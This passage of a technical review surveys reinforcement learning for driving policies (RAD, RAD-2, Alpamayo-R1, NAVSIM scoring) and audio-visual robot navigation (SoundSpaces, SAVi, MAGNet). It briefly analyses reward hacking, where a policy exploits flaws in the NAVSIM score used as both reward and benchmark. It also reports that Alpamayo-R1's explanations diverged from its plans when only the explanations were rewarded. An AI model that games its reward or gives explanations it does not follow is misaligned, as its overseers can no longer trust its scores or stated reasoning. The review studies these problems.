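Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th blob and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If a grey blob with an opacity of 0.6 lies in front of a red one with an opacity of 0.9, the grey blob supplies 60% of the colour, the red one 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, and whatever lies behind them the remaining 4%. Training adjusts the blobs until the drawn images match the recorded ones. The computer can then draw the street from positions the recording car never occupied.

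The recording constrains how the blobs look only from where the cameras were. If the blobs for a road sign 20 metres ahead end up at 22 metres, they can still look right from the recorded path. But from 2 metres to the side, the sign appears 5.2 degrees from straight ahead instead of 5.7. No camera recorded the far side of a parked van, so the blobs there have no image to match.

A learned world model avoids this dependence on one street. It takes recent camera frames and the car's next action and generates the frames that should follow, so it can produce scenes that nobody recorded. In *2025 Research Wrap-Up*, kashyap7x writes that such models often handle hazardous or non-expert behaviour poorly because their training data contain little of it. This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, which deliberately tries out bad actions. A model trained without crashes might generate a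 clear road where a barrier stood, and the policy would earn a reward for driving into it. One world model, ReSim, adds simulated CARLA drives to its real footage for this reason. Yang and colleagues argue that, for training a policy, accurate prediction of collisions, other drivers' reactions and progress matters more than realistic pixels.

### RAD: trial and error in 3,968 rebuilt scenes

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *RAD* what they believe is the first end-to-end driving policy trained by RL in such photorealistic scenes. From 2,000 hours of human driving, they chose 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision and rebuilt each one with Gaussian splatting. They used 3,968 scenes for training and 337 for testing. The policy receives navigation information, the car's motion and images from several cameras, but no LiDAR data. It chooses one steering action and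 one speed action for each half-second.

Training had three stages:

1. Labels for lanes and other road users trained the perception layers.
2. Imitation of human driving trained a separate image encoder and the planning layers.
3. PPO steps in the rebuilt scenes alternated with imitation steps on the human recordings. Both updated the layers from the second stage, while the perception layers stayed frozen.

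The reward therefore updated an image encoder that imitation had already trained. The reward consisted only of penalties for hitting a moving road user, hitting a static object, straying too far from the human driver's path, and turning too far from the human driver's heading. Any of these events ended the episode, because the rendered images usually become noisy afterwards.

The mix of PPO and imitation in the third stage made a large difference:

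| PPO steps per imitation step | Collision rate in the test scenes |
|---|---|
| imitation only | 22.9% |
| 2 | 13.7% |
| 4 | 8.9% |
| 8 | 12.5% |
| PPO only | 14.3% |

In 337 scenes, the best mix of PPO and imitation training had about 30 collisions and imitation alone had about 77, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Four PPO steps led to only about 12 fewer collisions than eight, and Gao and colleagues seem to have compared the ratios on the same scenes they used for the final result. The paper's headline figure of three times fewer collisions is relative to VADv2, an older imitation-trained policy. Relative to RAD's own imitation-only version, the factor is 2.6.

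Gao and colleagues combined PPO with training objectives that indicate the direction of the right correction, such as braking for a collision ahead or steering right when the obstacle is on the left. Without these objectives, the collision rate was 24.9%, no better than imitation. With the objectives but without PPO, it was 18.7%. Much of the benefit thus depended on hand-written rules that use each obstacle's position in the simulator.

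One of those rules encourages the policy to accelerate if a vehicle hits the car from behind. This exposes the main weakness of the rebuilt scenes, which is that all other road users in RAD repeat their recorded movements, so the vehicle behind does not brake in response to the policy. For example, the human driver may have passed a crossing at 10 metres per second, with another car following 15 metres behind at the same speed. If a more careful policy slows to 5 metres per second because a pedestrian is standing near the kerb, the replayed car closes the gap by 5 metres every second and hits it after three seconds, so the policy is penalised for being careful. The opposite error is also possible, because a driver who slowed down to let the human merge will do so again in the replay, even if the policy merges in a way that would have made a real driver refuse to give way.

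Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic doesn't react to the policy's car and that the rendering is weakest for pedestrians, views that no camera recorded, and low light. A low collision rate in these scenes is therefore least informative about how safely the policy drives near pedestrians at night.

Another group had a similar result with a system called World Engine. According to a summary of a lecture by Andreas Geiger in KE:SAI's *Talks*, RL in rebuilt dangerous scenes reduced the system's collisions by 45%, the same improvement as from using 14 times more data in the initial training.

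### Scoring plans against one another

PPO needs a critic, and training one for a model with billions of parameters is expensive. Most teams that post-train a vision-language-action model (VLA) therefore use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model samples several plans for the same scene, and a reward function scores each of them. The advantage of plan i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

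where rᵢ is its score. Training then makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, usually with PPO's clip and a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model.

For example, a car catching up with a cyclist might have four candidate plans. The first hits the cyclist and scores 0. The second stops and stays stopped (0.6), the third follows slowly (0.8), and the fourth waits for a gap and passes with plenty of room (1.0). The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the advantages are −1.6, 0, 0.5 and 1.1. The update moves probability from the first plan towards the third and fourth.

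If all four plans hit the cyclist and score 0, every advantage is 0, just as in a quiet scene where every plan scores well. The zero advantages do more harm in the cyclist scene, because the model learns nothing from a scene in which it always fails. Yang and colleagues describe one remedy, ELF-VLA, which diagnoses what went wrong in the planning, reasoning or execution when every plan in a group scores 0.

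Nearly equal scores cause a different problem. If three plans score 0.90 and one scores 0.91, the standard deviation is only 0.0043, and the best plan gets an advantage of 1.7. That is larger than the safe overtaking plan's advantage, even though the 0.01 difference in score may be noise.

### RAD-2: reward training for the part that chooses

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-2*, deal with this by discarding scenes whose rewards hardly vary. This left the collision rate almost unchanged (33.7% compared with 34.0%) but raised the share of scenes in which the car made full progress from 66% to 73%.

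RAD-2 splits the policy into a generator and a scorer. The generator, which first learned by imitation from 50,000 hours of driving, proposes 32 plans from the features of several cameras, and the scorer picks one. GRPO trains only the scorer, on groups of four complete drives from the same starting point. The car keeps to each chosen plan for several steps so that the reward for a drive more closely reflects the scorer's choices.

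Rendering images for all these drives would be slow. RAD-2 instead takes the bird's-eye features that the network computed from the recording and shifts and rotates them to match the car's new position. This is fast, but no new camera images enter the network, so the reward cannot improve how the network extracts features from images.

When a drive comes too close to a collision, a rule shortens the distance the plan covers, and the generator learns to reproduce the slower plan. The paper's results table labels this step RL, but it is closer to imitating a corrected plan.

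| Version | Collision rate, risky scenes | Full progress, slow-traffic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.3% | 51.6% |
| Generator corrected by the rule | 28.7% | 39.1% |
| Scorer trained by GRPO | 33.7% | 72.8% |
| Both, plus further imitation | 23.4% | 73.6% |

The rule reduced collisions more than GRPO did, but made the car too slow. The scorer improved both measures, which is better evidence for reward training. But no version used a scorer trained another way, so part of the gain may come simply from choosing among 32 plans.

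The starting collision rate of 53.3% comes from risky test scenes that the team selected by running the imitation-trained generator and keeping those where it came close to trouble. This selection favours any later version over the starting one, though three other imitation-trained planners collided even more often in these scenes.

On a separate set of 256 scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting, RAD-2 collided in 25.0% and the original RAD in 28.1%, a difference of only eight scenes. RAD's collision rate on its own benchmark was 8.9%, so rates from different sets of scenes are not comparable, even for the same method.

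### Alpamayo-R1: rewards for explanations and for driving

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA that writes a short explanation of what it will do and then plans a path for the next six seconds. Its inputs are two front cameras and the car's recent motion, with an optional route. The model first learned by imitation, from a collection of 80,000 hours of driving. Its version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each plan then gets a weight of

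exp(βAᵢ) / Σ exp(βAⱼ)

where β sets how strongly the training favours the best plans. With β = 5, the four plans for the cyclist get weights of 0.4%, 9%, 24% and 66%. In the group with three scores of 0.90 and one of 0.91, the best plan gets 26% and the others just under 25% each, so a tiny difference in score has only a tiny effect.

The reward has three parts. A large language model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference. A rule checks whether the explanation matches the planned path. The third part penalises collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human's path. NVIDIA added the parts one after another to a version with 0.5 billion parameters:

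| Reward | Explanation grade | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (imitation only) | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| explanation | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| explanation and match | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| all three | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When the reward covered only the explanation, the model's explanations were graded higher, but the model followed them less often. This is a concern for anyone who judges a policy's safety by its written explanations. Close encounters with other road users fell most when the reward penalised collisions directly.

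These figures come from plans for recorded scenes, not from closed-loop drives. *Alpamayo-R1* also reports that the share of closed-loop tests in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, but that compares models trained with and without explanations, so it does not measure the effect of the reward. NVIDIA has since released *AlpaGym*, software that runs Alpamayo 1.5, a successor with 10 billion parameters, in a closed-loop simulator and trains it on the consequences of its own steering.

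### How NAVSIM computes its score

Rewards for recorded scenes often come from a benchmark, most often NAVSIM. Version 1 simulates a single four-second plan, and the rest of the traffic does not react to it, as *NAVSIM* (2024) explains. *DriveDPO* (2025) gives the formula for the score:

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP is the car's progress relative to a rule-based planner's, TTC indicates whether it keeps a safe time to collision, and C measures comfort. A safe and comfortable plan with a progress value of 0.8 scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.92, usually written as 92. The same plan scores 0 if it leaves the drivable area. A car that stands still on an empty road scores 7/12, or 58, because it is safe and comfortable but makes no progress.

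NAVSIM's scoring is an improvement on measuring the distance to the human's path. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), by the research group behind NAVSIM, gives an example in which the human drove at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h is 18.75 metres from the human's path on average, while a plan that swerves off the road is only 0.90 metres away. On a simplified NAVSIM score, the first plan gets 0.70 and the second gets 0.

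Version 1 has no term for traffic lights, so a plan that runs a red light without hitting anyone loses no points. Version 2 adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and *Driving on Memory* (2026) notes that its traffic reacts by a simple car-following rule. Version 2 also tests recovery. Before the test, Gaussian splatting renders the scene from other positions, directions and speeds, and the policy plans again from those images. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that version 2 averages the scores from these follow-up scenes, giving more weight to scenes that start close to where the first plan ended, and multiplies the first plan's score by that average. For example, suppose the first plan scores 0.9, a nearby follow-up with a weight of 0.8 also scores 0.9, and a distant one with a weight of 0.2 scores 0.4. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8,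 so the final score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The images for these follow-ups exist before the policy makes its first plan, so version 2 is still not fully closed-loop. But according to Geiger's lecture summary, version 2's scores correlate far better with closed-loop driving than the older distance measures do.

### When the test score is also the reward

Yang and colleagues report that the NAVSIM score is commonly used directly as a reward. *FlowR2A* (2026), for example, uses it both to construct the reward and to evaluate the finished policy. The score is attractive because it takes little computation and covers several aspects of driving. But when the same score is used for both training and evaluation, a higher result mainly shows that training succeeded in raising the score. It is weaker evidence of better driving, because the policy may also have learned to exploit flaws in the formula.

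A policy could learn to follow the car ahead more closely while staying just within the limit for time to collision. If this raises its progress value from 0.80 to 0.90, its score rises by 5 × 0.1 / 12, or 4.2 points. That gain is larger than the three-point range containing nearly all the version 1 scores in the July 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues. The replayed car ahead never brakes harder than it did in the recording, so the test may never penalise the smaller gap.

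The three policies in the survey with results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive rank differently on the two:

| Policy | NAVSIM v1 score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 40.45% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 30.62% |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 57.73% |

*DriveZero* reports that the human driver's recorded paths score 94.8. EvaDrive scores slightly higher but fails on more than half of Bench2Drive's short routes. DriveDPO, which learned from pairs of plans ranked partly by rule-based safety scores, fails on more than two-thirds of those routes.

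The table shows that a policy can score close to the human on NAVSIM and still drive poorly in closed loop. Three policies are too few to conclude that EvaDrive and DriveDPO learned to exploit NAVSIM, and there are other possible explanations. Bench2Drive uses CARLA's artificial images, and a team may have put less work into training for it. *Driving on Memory* also finds that the two benchmarks require very different amounts of interaction with other traffic.

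HUGSIM is a closer comparison because its images also come from real recordings and its vehicles react to the policy's car, according to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026). DrivoR, the policy in *Driving on Registers* (2026), trained only on NAVSIM and set a record on the hard scenes in NAVSIM version 2. Without further training, it reached only 49.8% route completion in HUGSIM and a driving score of 35.7, which was still the highest in the comparison.

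### A small imitation-trained policy beats Alpamayo in AlpaSim

NAVSIM's designers now think researchers should move to a harder task. They point out that a policy can score well on NAVSIM while needing too much memory or time to run in a car, and that teams add a lot of complexity for marginal gains. With NVIDIA and the Hong Kong research group OpenDriveLab, they have organised a challenge in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator. AlpaSim uses Gaussian splatting to render scenes from recordings and draws new images after every action. Policies must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce ten plans a second. The official test uses thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries and measures how long a policy drives without causing an incident, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

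In November 2026, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* reported that a policy with 68 million parameters had beaten Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. Alpamayo 1.5 is about 150 times as large. The policy trained in less than a day on one machine with eight GPUs, using about 1,800 hours of public recordings. It receives the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, three points on the route ahead. The network could also use LiDAR, but KE:SAI left it out because not all six of its test benchmarks provide it.

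None of the three training stages used a reward:

1. In "pretraining", the network learned from labels to recognise the road and the objects on it.
2. In "midtraining", it received the car's speed and learned to imitate human driving, without any route points.
3. In "posttraining", it learned to follow the route points while its image-processing layers stayed frozen.

Despite its name, the last stage is still imitation. The order of the stages prevents two shortcuts: keeping the current speed, a form of the copycat problem, and steering towards the next route point without regard to the road. Even in the third stage, training hides each of the three route points with 91% probability, so all three are missing in 0.91³, or 75%, of the examples, where the policy has to rely on the camera.

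This is impressive evidence that careful imitation works, but it doesn't test whether reward training helps. The two teams' models differ in size, data, inputs and architecture, and KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes. On the other benchmarks, KE:SAI compared its policy only with policies trained purely on human driving, which excludes systems like RAD-2. A more direct experiment would add closed-loop RL to the small policy, but nobody has yet published one.

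AlpaSim's results also depend on how it handles rendering errors and traffic. For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA used 75 difficult 20-second scenes with replayed traffic, and excluded any incident more than 4 metres from the recorded path. The exclusion is reasonable, because the images there may be wrong and the policy might be reacting to a rendering error. But it also means that a car could swerve 5 metres off the path and hit a parked vehicle, and the collision would not count. NVIDIA plans to add more traffic models to AlpaSim, which would help with the replayed traffic but not with the views missing from the recordings.

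## Simulated robots that navigate by sight and sound

Unlike the driving policies described so far, simulated indoor robots use microphones, because sound can lead them to something outside the camera's view, such as a phone ringing in another room. They are also a clear example of strictly end-to-end reinforcement learning from two modalities.

*SoundSpaces* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the founding experiment, added sound to Habitat, an open-source simulator that renders camera images inside scans of real buildings. The experiment used 85 scans from Matterport3D, a collection of homes and other indoor spaces with an average floor area of 517 square metres, and 18 from Replica, whose apartments, offices and rooms average 47 square metres.

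### How the simulator produces sound

Sound from a phone reaches a robot directly and also as echoes from walls, floors and furniture. A *room impulse response* describes this pattern for one position of the phone and one position of the robot. It is what the robot would receive if the phone made a single sharp click. SoundSpaces calculates these responses in advance from the building's shape and surface materials, then combines them with any recording:

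y(t) = Σ h(τ) · x(t − τ)

Here x is the recording, h is the impulse response, τ runs over all delays, and y is the sound at the ear. Suppose h is 1 at a delay of 10 milliseconds, 0.4 at 30 milliseconds and zero elsewhere. The ear receives the ring after 10 milliseconds, and an echo at 40% of its strength 20 milliseconds later. The robot's two ears have slightly different impulse responses, and the resulting differences in timing and loudness carry information about the sound's direction.

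Calculating the responses in advance makes training fast, but the robot can only stand at points where a response exists. These points form a grid with a spacing of 0.5 metres in Replica and 1 metre in Matterport3D. The average Matterport3D building has 243 points, so a building of that size needs 243² = 59,049 responses, one for each pair of points.

### A network trained entirely by reward

At each step, the policy receives a small colour or depth image and one second of sound. The sound arrives as two *spectrograms*, one per ear, which show how strong each frequency is at each moment. Separate encoders turn the image and the sound into 512 numbers each. A recurrent network combines them with its summary of earlier steps, and two output layers are the actor and critic.

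The policy can move the robot forward to the next grid point, turn it left or right, or stop. PPO trains the whole network with a simple reward:

- 10 points for stopping at the goal
- 1 point for a step that shortens the remaining walking distance, and −1 for a step that lengthens it
- −0.01 points for each time step

A direct route of 12 steps forward, three turns and a stop earns 12 + 10 − 0.16 = 21.84 points. The simulator needs its exact map to calculate the walking distance, so the reward depends on privileged information, but the policy never receives the map.

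Training took 60 million steps and 210 GPU hours for Matterport3D, and half as much for Replica. The reward failed to train the encoders in the driving experiments by Toromanoff and colleagues. It probably succeeded here because the images were small, the robot had only four actions and there was no traffic.

### What sound added

Chen, Jain and colleagues gave the robot information about the goal in three ways. One version received a pointer with the exact direction and distance, as if from a perfect GPS. Another received only the ringing of a phone at the goal, and a third received both. All the test buildings were new to the policy. The table gives SPL, the success rate with a penalty for detours:

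| Buildings | Image | Pointer | Sound | Pointer and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matterport3D | none | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Matterport3D | colour | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Matterport3D | depth | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Replica | none | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Replica | colour | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Replica | depth | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Adding sound to the pointer raised SPL in all six comparisons, by between 0.04 and 0.20. Sound without the pointer also did slightly better than a perfect pointer in Matterport3D, and much better in Replica. A likely reason is that the pointer points straight at the phone, even through walls, while much of the sound comes through doors and can lead the robot to them. Chen, Jain and colleagues suggest that the advantage is larger in Replica because more routes there pass through several rooms. When they added random errors to the pointer, the policy that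 relied on it got worse, while the sound-only policy was unaffected.

Adding inputs sometimes lowered performance. In Replica, SPL fell from 0.67 to 0.63 when the sound-only policy gained a colour camera, and from 0.76 to 0.71 when the sound-and-depth policy gained a pointer. The first result contradicts the paper's claim that neither sense does as well alone. Joint training may have made poor use of the extra input, as in the supervised experiments on modality competition. The drops could also be due to chance, since the published standard deviations describe repeated tests and may not reflect variation between training runs.

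The policy relied on more than which side was louder. When Chen, Jain and colleagues trained a version that received only the loudness at each ear, SPL fell from 0.76 to 0.29 in Replica and from 0.55 to 0.01 in Matterport3D.

### Unfamiliar sounds

All the results above come from training and testing on the same telephone ring. In a harder test, Chen, Jain and colleagues divided 102 sounds into 73 for training, 11 for validation and 18 for testing. With a depth camera and no pointer, the policy's SPL in Matterport3D was 0.45 for the training sounds and 0.34 for new ones. In Replica, it fell from 0.65 to 0.45.

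With the pointer, unfamiliar sounds reduced SPL much less, from 0.57 to 0.54 in Matterport3D and from 0.72 to 0.71 in Replica. The robot could still find its way around furniture, so the main loss was in working out the goal's position from a new sound. The policy doesn't need to identify the sound, since the building has only one source, but the network had apparently tied its estimates of direction and distance to the frequencies in its training sounds.

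### What the first simulation left out

SoundSpaces made the task easier or less realistic in several ways:

- The robot moved only between grid points, and every movement either succeeded exactly or did not happen.
- Walking into a wall cost one lost time step, or 0.01 points, so the reward barely discouraged collisions.
- One source made all the sound, and the robot could hear it from the start.
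- The goal was invisible, so the camera could help avoid obstacles but could not confirm that the robot had arrived.

Later work removed some of these simplifications. A 2024 project on acoustic field prediction also took the task to a physical robot.

### Waypoints and competing sounds

*Learning to Set Waypoints for Audio-Visual Navigation* (Chen, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) introduced AV-WaN, whose policy chooses waypoints, nearby points for the robot to move to. This is a more efficient way to cross a large house than choosing one step at a time. A conventional planner finds a path to each waypoint on a map built from the robot's depth images. The policy receives this map and a second one that records how loud the sound was at each place the robot has visited. PPO trains the policy to choose waypoints, but the planner needs no training, so AV-WaN is partly modular.

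In unseen Matterport3D buildings with the familiar ring, AV-WaN succeeded in 94% of episodes, compared with 71% for the original SoundSpaces policy. SPL rose from 0.55 to 0.72. Most of that gain came from the waypoints, since a version with both maps that chose single steps instead of waypoints reached only 0.44.

The evidence for unfamiliar sounds is weaker. In Matterport3D, AV-WaN's success rate was 57%, against 40% for the older policy, but in Replica the two were nearly equal at 53% and 51%. Chen, Majumder and colleagues call the loudness map critical for unfamiliar sounds, yet in Replica the success rate was higher without it (63%) than with it (53%). Their rerun of the SoundSpaces policy had an SPL of 0.35 on unfamiliar sounds in Replica, lower than the 0.45 in the original publication. AV-WaN also scored 0.35 there.

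Chen, Majumder and colleagues also played a second, unfamiliar sound from a random place while the robot looked for the phone. AV-WaN's SPL fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.83 in Replica and from 0.72 to 0.71 in Matterport3D. But the robot always had to find the same ring, so it could learn to recognize that sound and ignore others.

*Semantic Audio-Visual Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes other studies that made the sound source move or added an attacker that interferes with the sound. Most of this work kept the robot on a grid and had the target make sound throughout the episode.

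SAVi, a policy from 2021, guides a robot to a visible object, such as a creaking chair, whose sound may stop before the robot arrives. It estimates the object's position and category from the sound, keeps those estimates after the sound stops, and stores earlier observations in a transformer's memory. The robot can then look for a chair, which was impossible in SoundSpaces because its goals were invisible. SAVi was trained with PPO.

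### Four combinations of houses and sounds

In *Knowledge-Driven Scene Priors for Semantic Audio-Visual Embodied Navigation*, Tatiya, Francis and colleagues (2022) tested simulated robots on all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar houses and sounds. Testing only familiar sounds in new houses would miss failures caused by unfamiliar sounds, and changing both at once would not show which change caused a failure. They also defined unfamiliar sounds more strictly than earlier tests of SAVi, which used new recordings of known object types. They withheld five of the 21 object types from training altogether.

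Their own policy, K-SAVEN, adds a graph of which objects and rooms tend to occur together. A squeak that suggests a chair, for example, can send the robot to a living room or an office. These are the success rates over 1,000 episodes per condition:

| Policy | Seen houses, heard objects | Seen houses, unheard objects | Unseen houses, heard objects | Unseen houses, unheard objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
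| SoundSpaces policy | 31.2% | 17.4% | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| SAVi | 67.2% | 21.7% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| K-SAVEN | 70.2% | 37.8% | 35.3% | 34.4% |

New houses lowered SAVi's success rate by 35 percentage points, new objects by 46, and both together by 52. If the two effects were independent, SAVi would keep 48% of its original success rate in new houses and 32% of the remainder with new objects, for a final rate of about 10%. The actual rate was 15%, which suggests that the effects overlap, with some episodes failing under either change alone.

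In unseen houses, K-SAVEN and SAVi are only 3 points apart with heard objects but 19 points apart with unheard objects. Seeing this change requires the crossed design, because a single test would measure only one of the two gaps.

That advantage for K-SAVEN is doubtful, however. Kondoh and Kanezaki (2025), in *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction*, point out that its sound classifier had been trained on all the sounds, including the supposedly unheard ones, and its image classifier on pictures from all 85 houses. When they retrained K-SAVEN without the unheard sounds and ran it on SAVi's original task, it succeeded in 21.1% of episodes with unheard sounds, compared with 24.7% for SAVi. The two tests define "unheard" differently, so the drop from 34.4% can't be attributed entirely to removing those sounds from training. To test a model on new conditions,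 researchers have to exclude those conditions from every training stage, including the training of parts that are later frozen.

### Learning to describe the route

Kondoh and Kanezaki used language to improve SAVi. They first trained a separate model on human-written route instructions, so that it could turn a series of images and actions into a sentence about where the robot had gone. While PPO trained the robot to navigate, its network also learned to predict these sentences. Training minimised

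L = L_RL + 0.1 · L_description

where L_RL is the PPO loss and L_description measures how badly the network predicts the sentence.

In unseen buildings, success rose from 31.6% to 37.4% with sounds heard in training and from 24.7% to 31.4% with unheard ones. The gain depended on what the network predicted as its extra task. With unheard sounds, success was only 25.3% when the network predicted the goal's category, and it fell to 22.5% when the network predicted descriptions of what the robot should do next. Kondoh and Kanezaki think future actions are too hard to predict when the sound is unfamiliar.

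### Leaving the grid

SoundSpaces 2.0 calculates the sound as the robot moves, so the robot can stand anywhere. Zeng and colleagues used it for a harder version of SAVi's task. In each quarter-second step, the robot moves forward 0.25 metres or turns 15 degrees, and it must stop within 1 metre of the source. The sound begins within the first 5 seconds and lasts 15 seconds on average. An ideal route takes about 78 actions, or almost 20 seconds, so the sound has often stopped before even a robot following that route could reach the source.

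The MAGNet policy uses a separate network to estimate a sounding object's category, direction and distance. The network updates these estimates using the robot's movements. For example, if the robot turns 15 degrees to the left after a phone has stopped ringing, the phone is now 15 degrees further to the right relative to the robot. This network learns from exact values provided by the simulator, while PPO trains the part of the policy that chooses the movements. A full training run takes about two weeks on four GPUs.

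In tests with buildings and sounds that were not in their training, MAGNet succeeded in 37.7% of episodes, SAVi in 25.6% and the original SoundSpaces policy in 21.3%, averaged over five runs. When a second object made a sound at the same time, MAGNet's success rate fell to 19.3% and SAVi's to 18.5%, even though both policies now received the correct category of the goal. The distractor removed nearly all of MAGNet's lead over SAVi, whereas a distractor had hardly affected AV-WaN when the target was always the same familiar ring.

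### Missions with several goals

*LH-AVLN* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot two to four objects to find, each specified by a category, a description or a photograph. The objects it has not yet found take turns making a sound, so the robot may hear one goal while looking for another. The robot must report each object from within 2 metres, and the mission succeeds only if it finds them all.

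The best system in the main comparison, PAG-Nav, completed only 3.1% of the missions. It combines pretrained models with a map and a planner, without further training. It uses sound to decide where to search, but reports an object only after confirming it visually. SAVi, which was not designed to take descriptions or photographs as goals, completed none.

Chen, Chang and colleagues also trained a policy called MAV-Nav. On 550 validation missions, it completed 2.2% when it had to find the objects in a fixed order and 6.0% when it could choose the order. These rates are low partly because completing a mission requires finding every object. In missions with a free order, MAV-Nav found 35.2% of the individual objects. If each search succeeded independently at that rate, the policy would complete 12% of missions with two objects, 4% with three and 2% with four. An equal mix of the three types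 would average 6%.

MAV-Nav was first trained with DAgger, in which a teacher supplies the correct actions. It was then trained with PPO, first on missions with two goals and then on full missions. Chen, Chang and colleagues say that training with PPO from the start tends to produce robots that report an object after a few steps or never report one, but they publish no scores for that version.

### Reward-trained policies against planning

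In November 2026, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues from Meta tested whether robots need a trained navigation policy. Their paper, *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, introduced AVNav-Bench, a set of navigation tests in 150 simulated houses, 28 of them reserved for the final test. The goal is either an image or a sound. Their world model, AVJ-WM, predicts future images and sounds for many possible paths, and a planner picks the paths whose predicted endings best match the goal. Neither the model nor the planner learns from a reward.

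| System | Goal 2 seconds ahead | Other room, 5–10 metres | Other room, 10–25 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVJ-WM with planner | 92.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| SoundSpaces policy, trained by RL | 57.2% | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| SAVi, trained by RL | 73.1% | 25.2% | 21.3% |

Planning worked much better for nearby goals, which were all images, but almost never reached goals in other rooms, where SAVi, a 2021 design, did best. To find the cause, Villar-Corrales and colleagues gave the planner the true distance to the goal instead of the world model's estimate. Success rose to 46.5% in the nearer rooms, so poor estimates explain much of the failure there. In the more distant rooms it rose only to 11.0%, about half of SAVi's rate, so the planner itself must also be a serious limit for those goals.

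This is good evidence that reward training can teach a robot to search beyond what it currently sees, but the comparison was unequal. SAVi practised for 300 million steps in the simulator, while AVJ-WM learned navigation from 9,702 recorded walks after pretraining on about 100,000 hours of video. Each reward-trained result also comes from a single training run. When the team trained the two policy networks by imitation instead, both succeeded on about 35% of the nearby goals, far less than with RL. The RL versions had much more practice, so this gap again reflects both the reward and the extra practice.

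Most of the newer learned policies still use RL, usually along with another kind of training:

| System | Inputs | Training |
|---|---|---|
| SAVi with descriptions, October 2025 | colour and depth images, sound, position | PPO, plus prediction of descriptions |
| MAGNet, March 2026 | colour and depth images, sound, position | PPO for the policy, exact labels for the goal network |
| PAG-Nav, July 2026 | colour and depth images, sound, position, goal specification | no training for the task |
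| MAV-Nav, July 2026 | colour and depth images, sound, position, goal specification | DAgger, then PPO |
| AVJ-WM, November 2026 | colour images, sound | prediction of recordings, no reward |

### Where the robots fail

A failed episode can mean that the robot misjudged where the sound came from, followed the wrong sound, got stuck behind an obstacle or stopped in the wrong place. Zeng and colleagues separated some of these causes by replacing MAGNet's hearing with exact information about the goal:

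| Information about the goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| MAGNet's own estimates | 37.7% |
| Exact category, direction and distance while the object sounds | 41.4% |
| The same information until the end of the episode | 75.0% |

Perfect hearing would add only about 4 percentage points. Knowing where the object is after it falls silent would add another 34, so losing track of the goal is the largest problem in this test. In the remaining 25% of episodes, the robot failed even with exact information throughout, so the cause must be its movement, search or decision to stop. Because the policies were trained separately, these differences only approximate each problem's share of the failures.

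A competing sound, or distractor, causes a different problem. It lowered MAGNet's success rate by 18 points, but made almost no difference when the robot had exact information throughout, with success at 74.3% instead of 75.0%. The distractor therefore harms MAGNet's estimate of the goal and not its movement. MAGNet reached the distractor by mistake in only 7.8% of episodes. More often, the mixture of sounds seems to have left the robot with a poor idea of where to go.

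The effect of obstacles is harder to isolate because few of these experiments count collisions or blocked movements. Chen, Majumder and colleagues observed that the original SoundSpaces policy failed when it moved back and forth around an obstacle. AV-WaN's planner helps to avoid this behavior.

Most of AV-WaN's failures happened close to the goal. When the phone was in a corner or beside a wall, the robot arrived quickly but then circled, because of strong echoes or errors in its map. In other episodes it stopped at a neighbouring grid point, perhaps because loudness changes little between points so close to the source.

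Kondoh and Kanezaki's robot also often came close without stopping at the right place. In one failed episode, it described its task as "wait near the couch" while still far from the chair it was looking for. Kondoh and Kanezaki suspect that the instructions used to train the description model caused this, because they come from a task that counts stopping within 3 metres as success, while SAVi's task requires stopping within 1 metre.

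In missions with several goals, reaching an object and reporting it are separate skills. When the goals had a fixed order, PAG-Nav reached the goal areas 66.5% of the time but received credit for only 17.5% of the objects. MAV-Nav's figures were 45.9% and 18.6% with a fixed order, and 42.9% and 35.2% when it could choose the order. Much of MAV-Nav's difficulty with a fixed order therefore seems to come from keeping track of which object is next rather than from failing to notice that it has arrived.

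## Experiments that remove or degrade a sensor

Giving MAGNet exact information about its goal showed how much its own estimates limited it. Most sensor experiments remove information instead, to find out what each sensor contributes or what happens when one fails. An experiment that answers one of these questions can be badly misleading about the other.

### Usefulness and dependence

Researchers can train a second policy without the sensor, switch the sensor off in a finished policy, or corrupt the sensor's data with fog, glare, dropped frames or misalignment. The following made-up success rates, for two policies that each use a camera and a LiDAR, show why the first two methods can give different results.

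| | Both sensors | Retrained without LiDAR | LiDAR switched off at test time |
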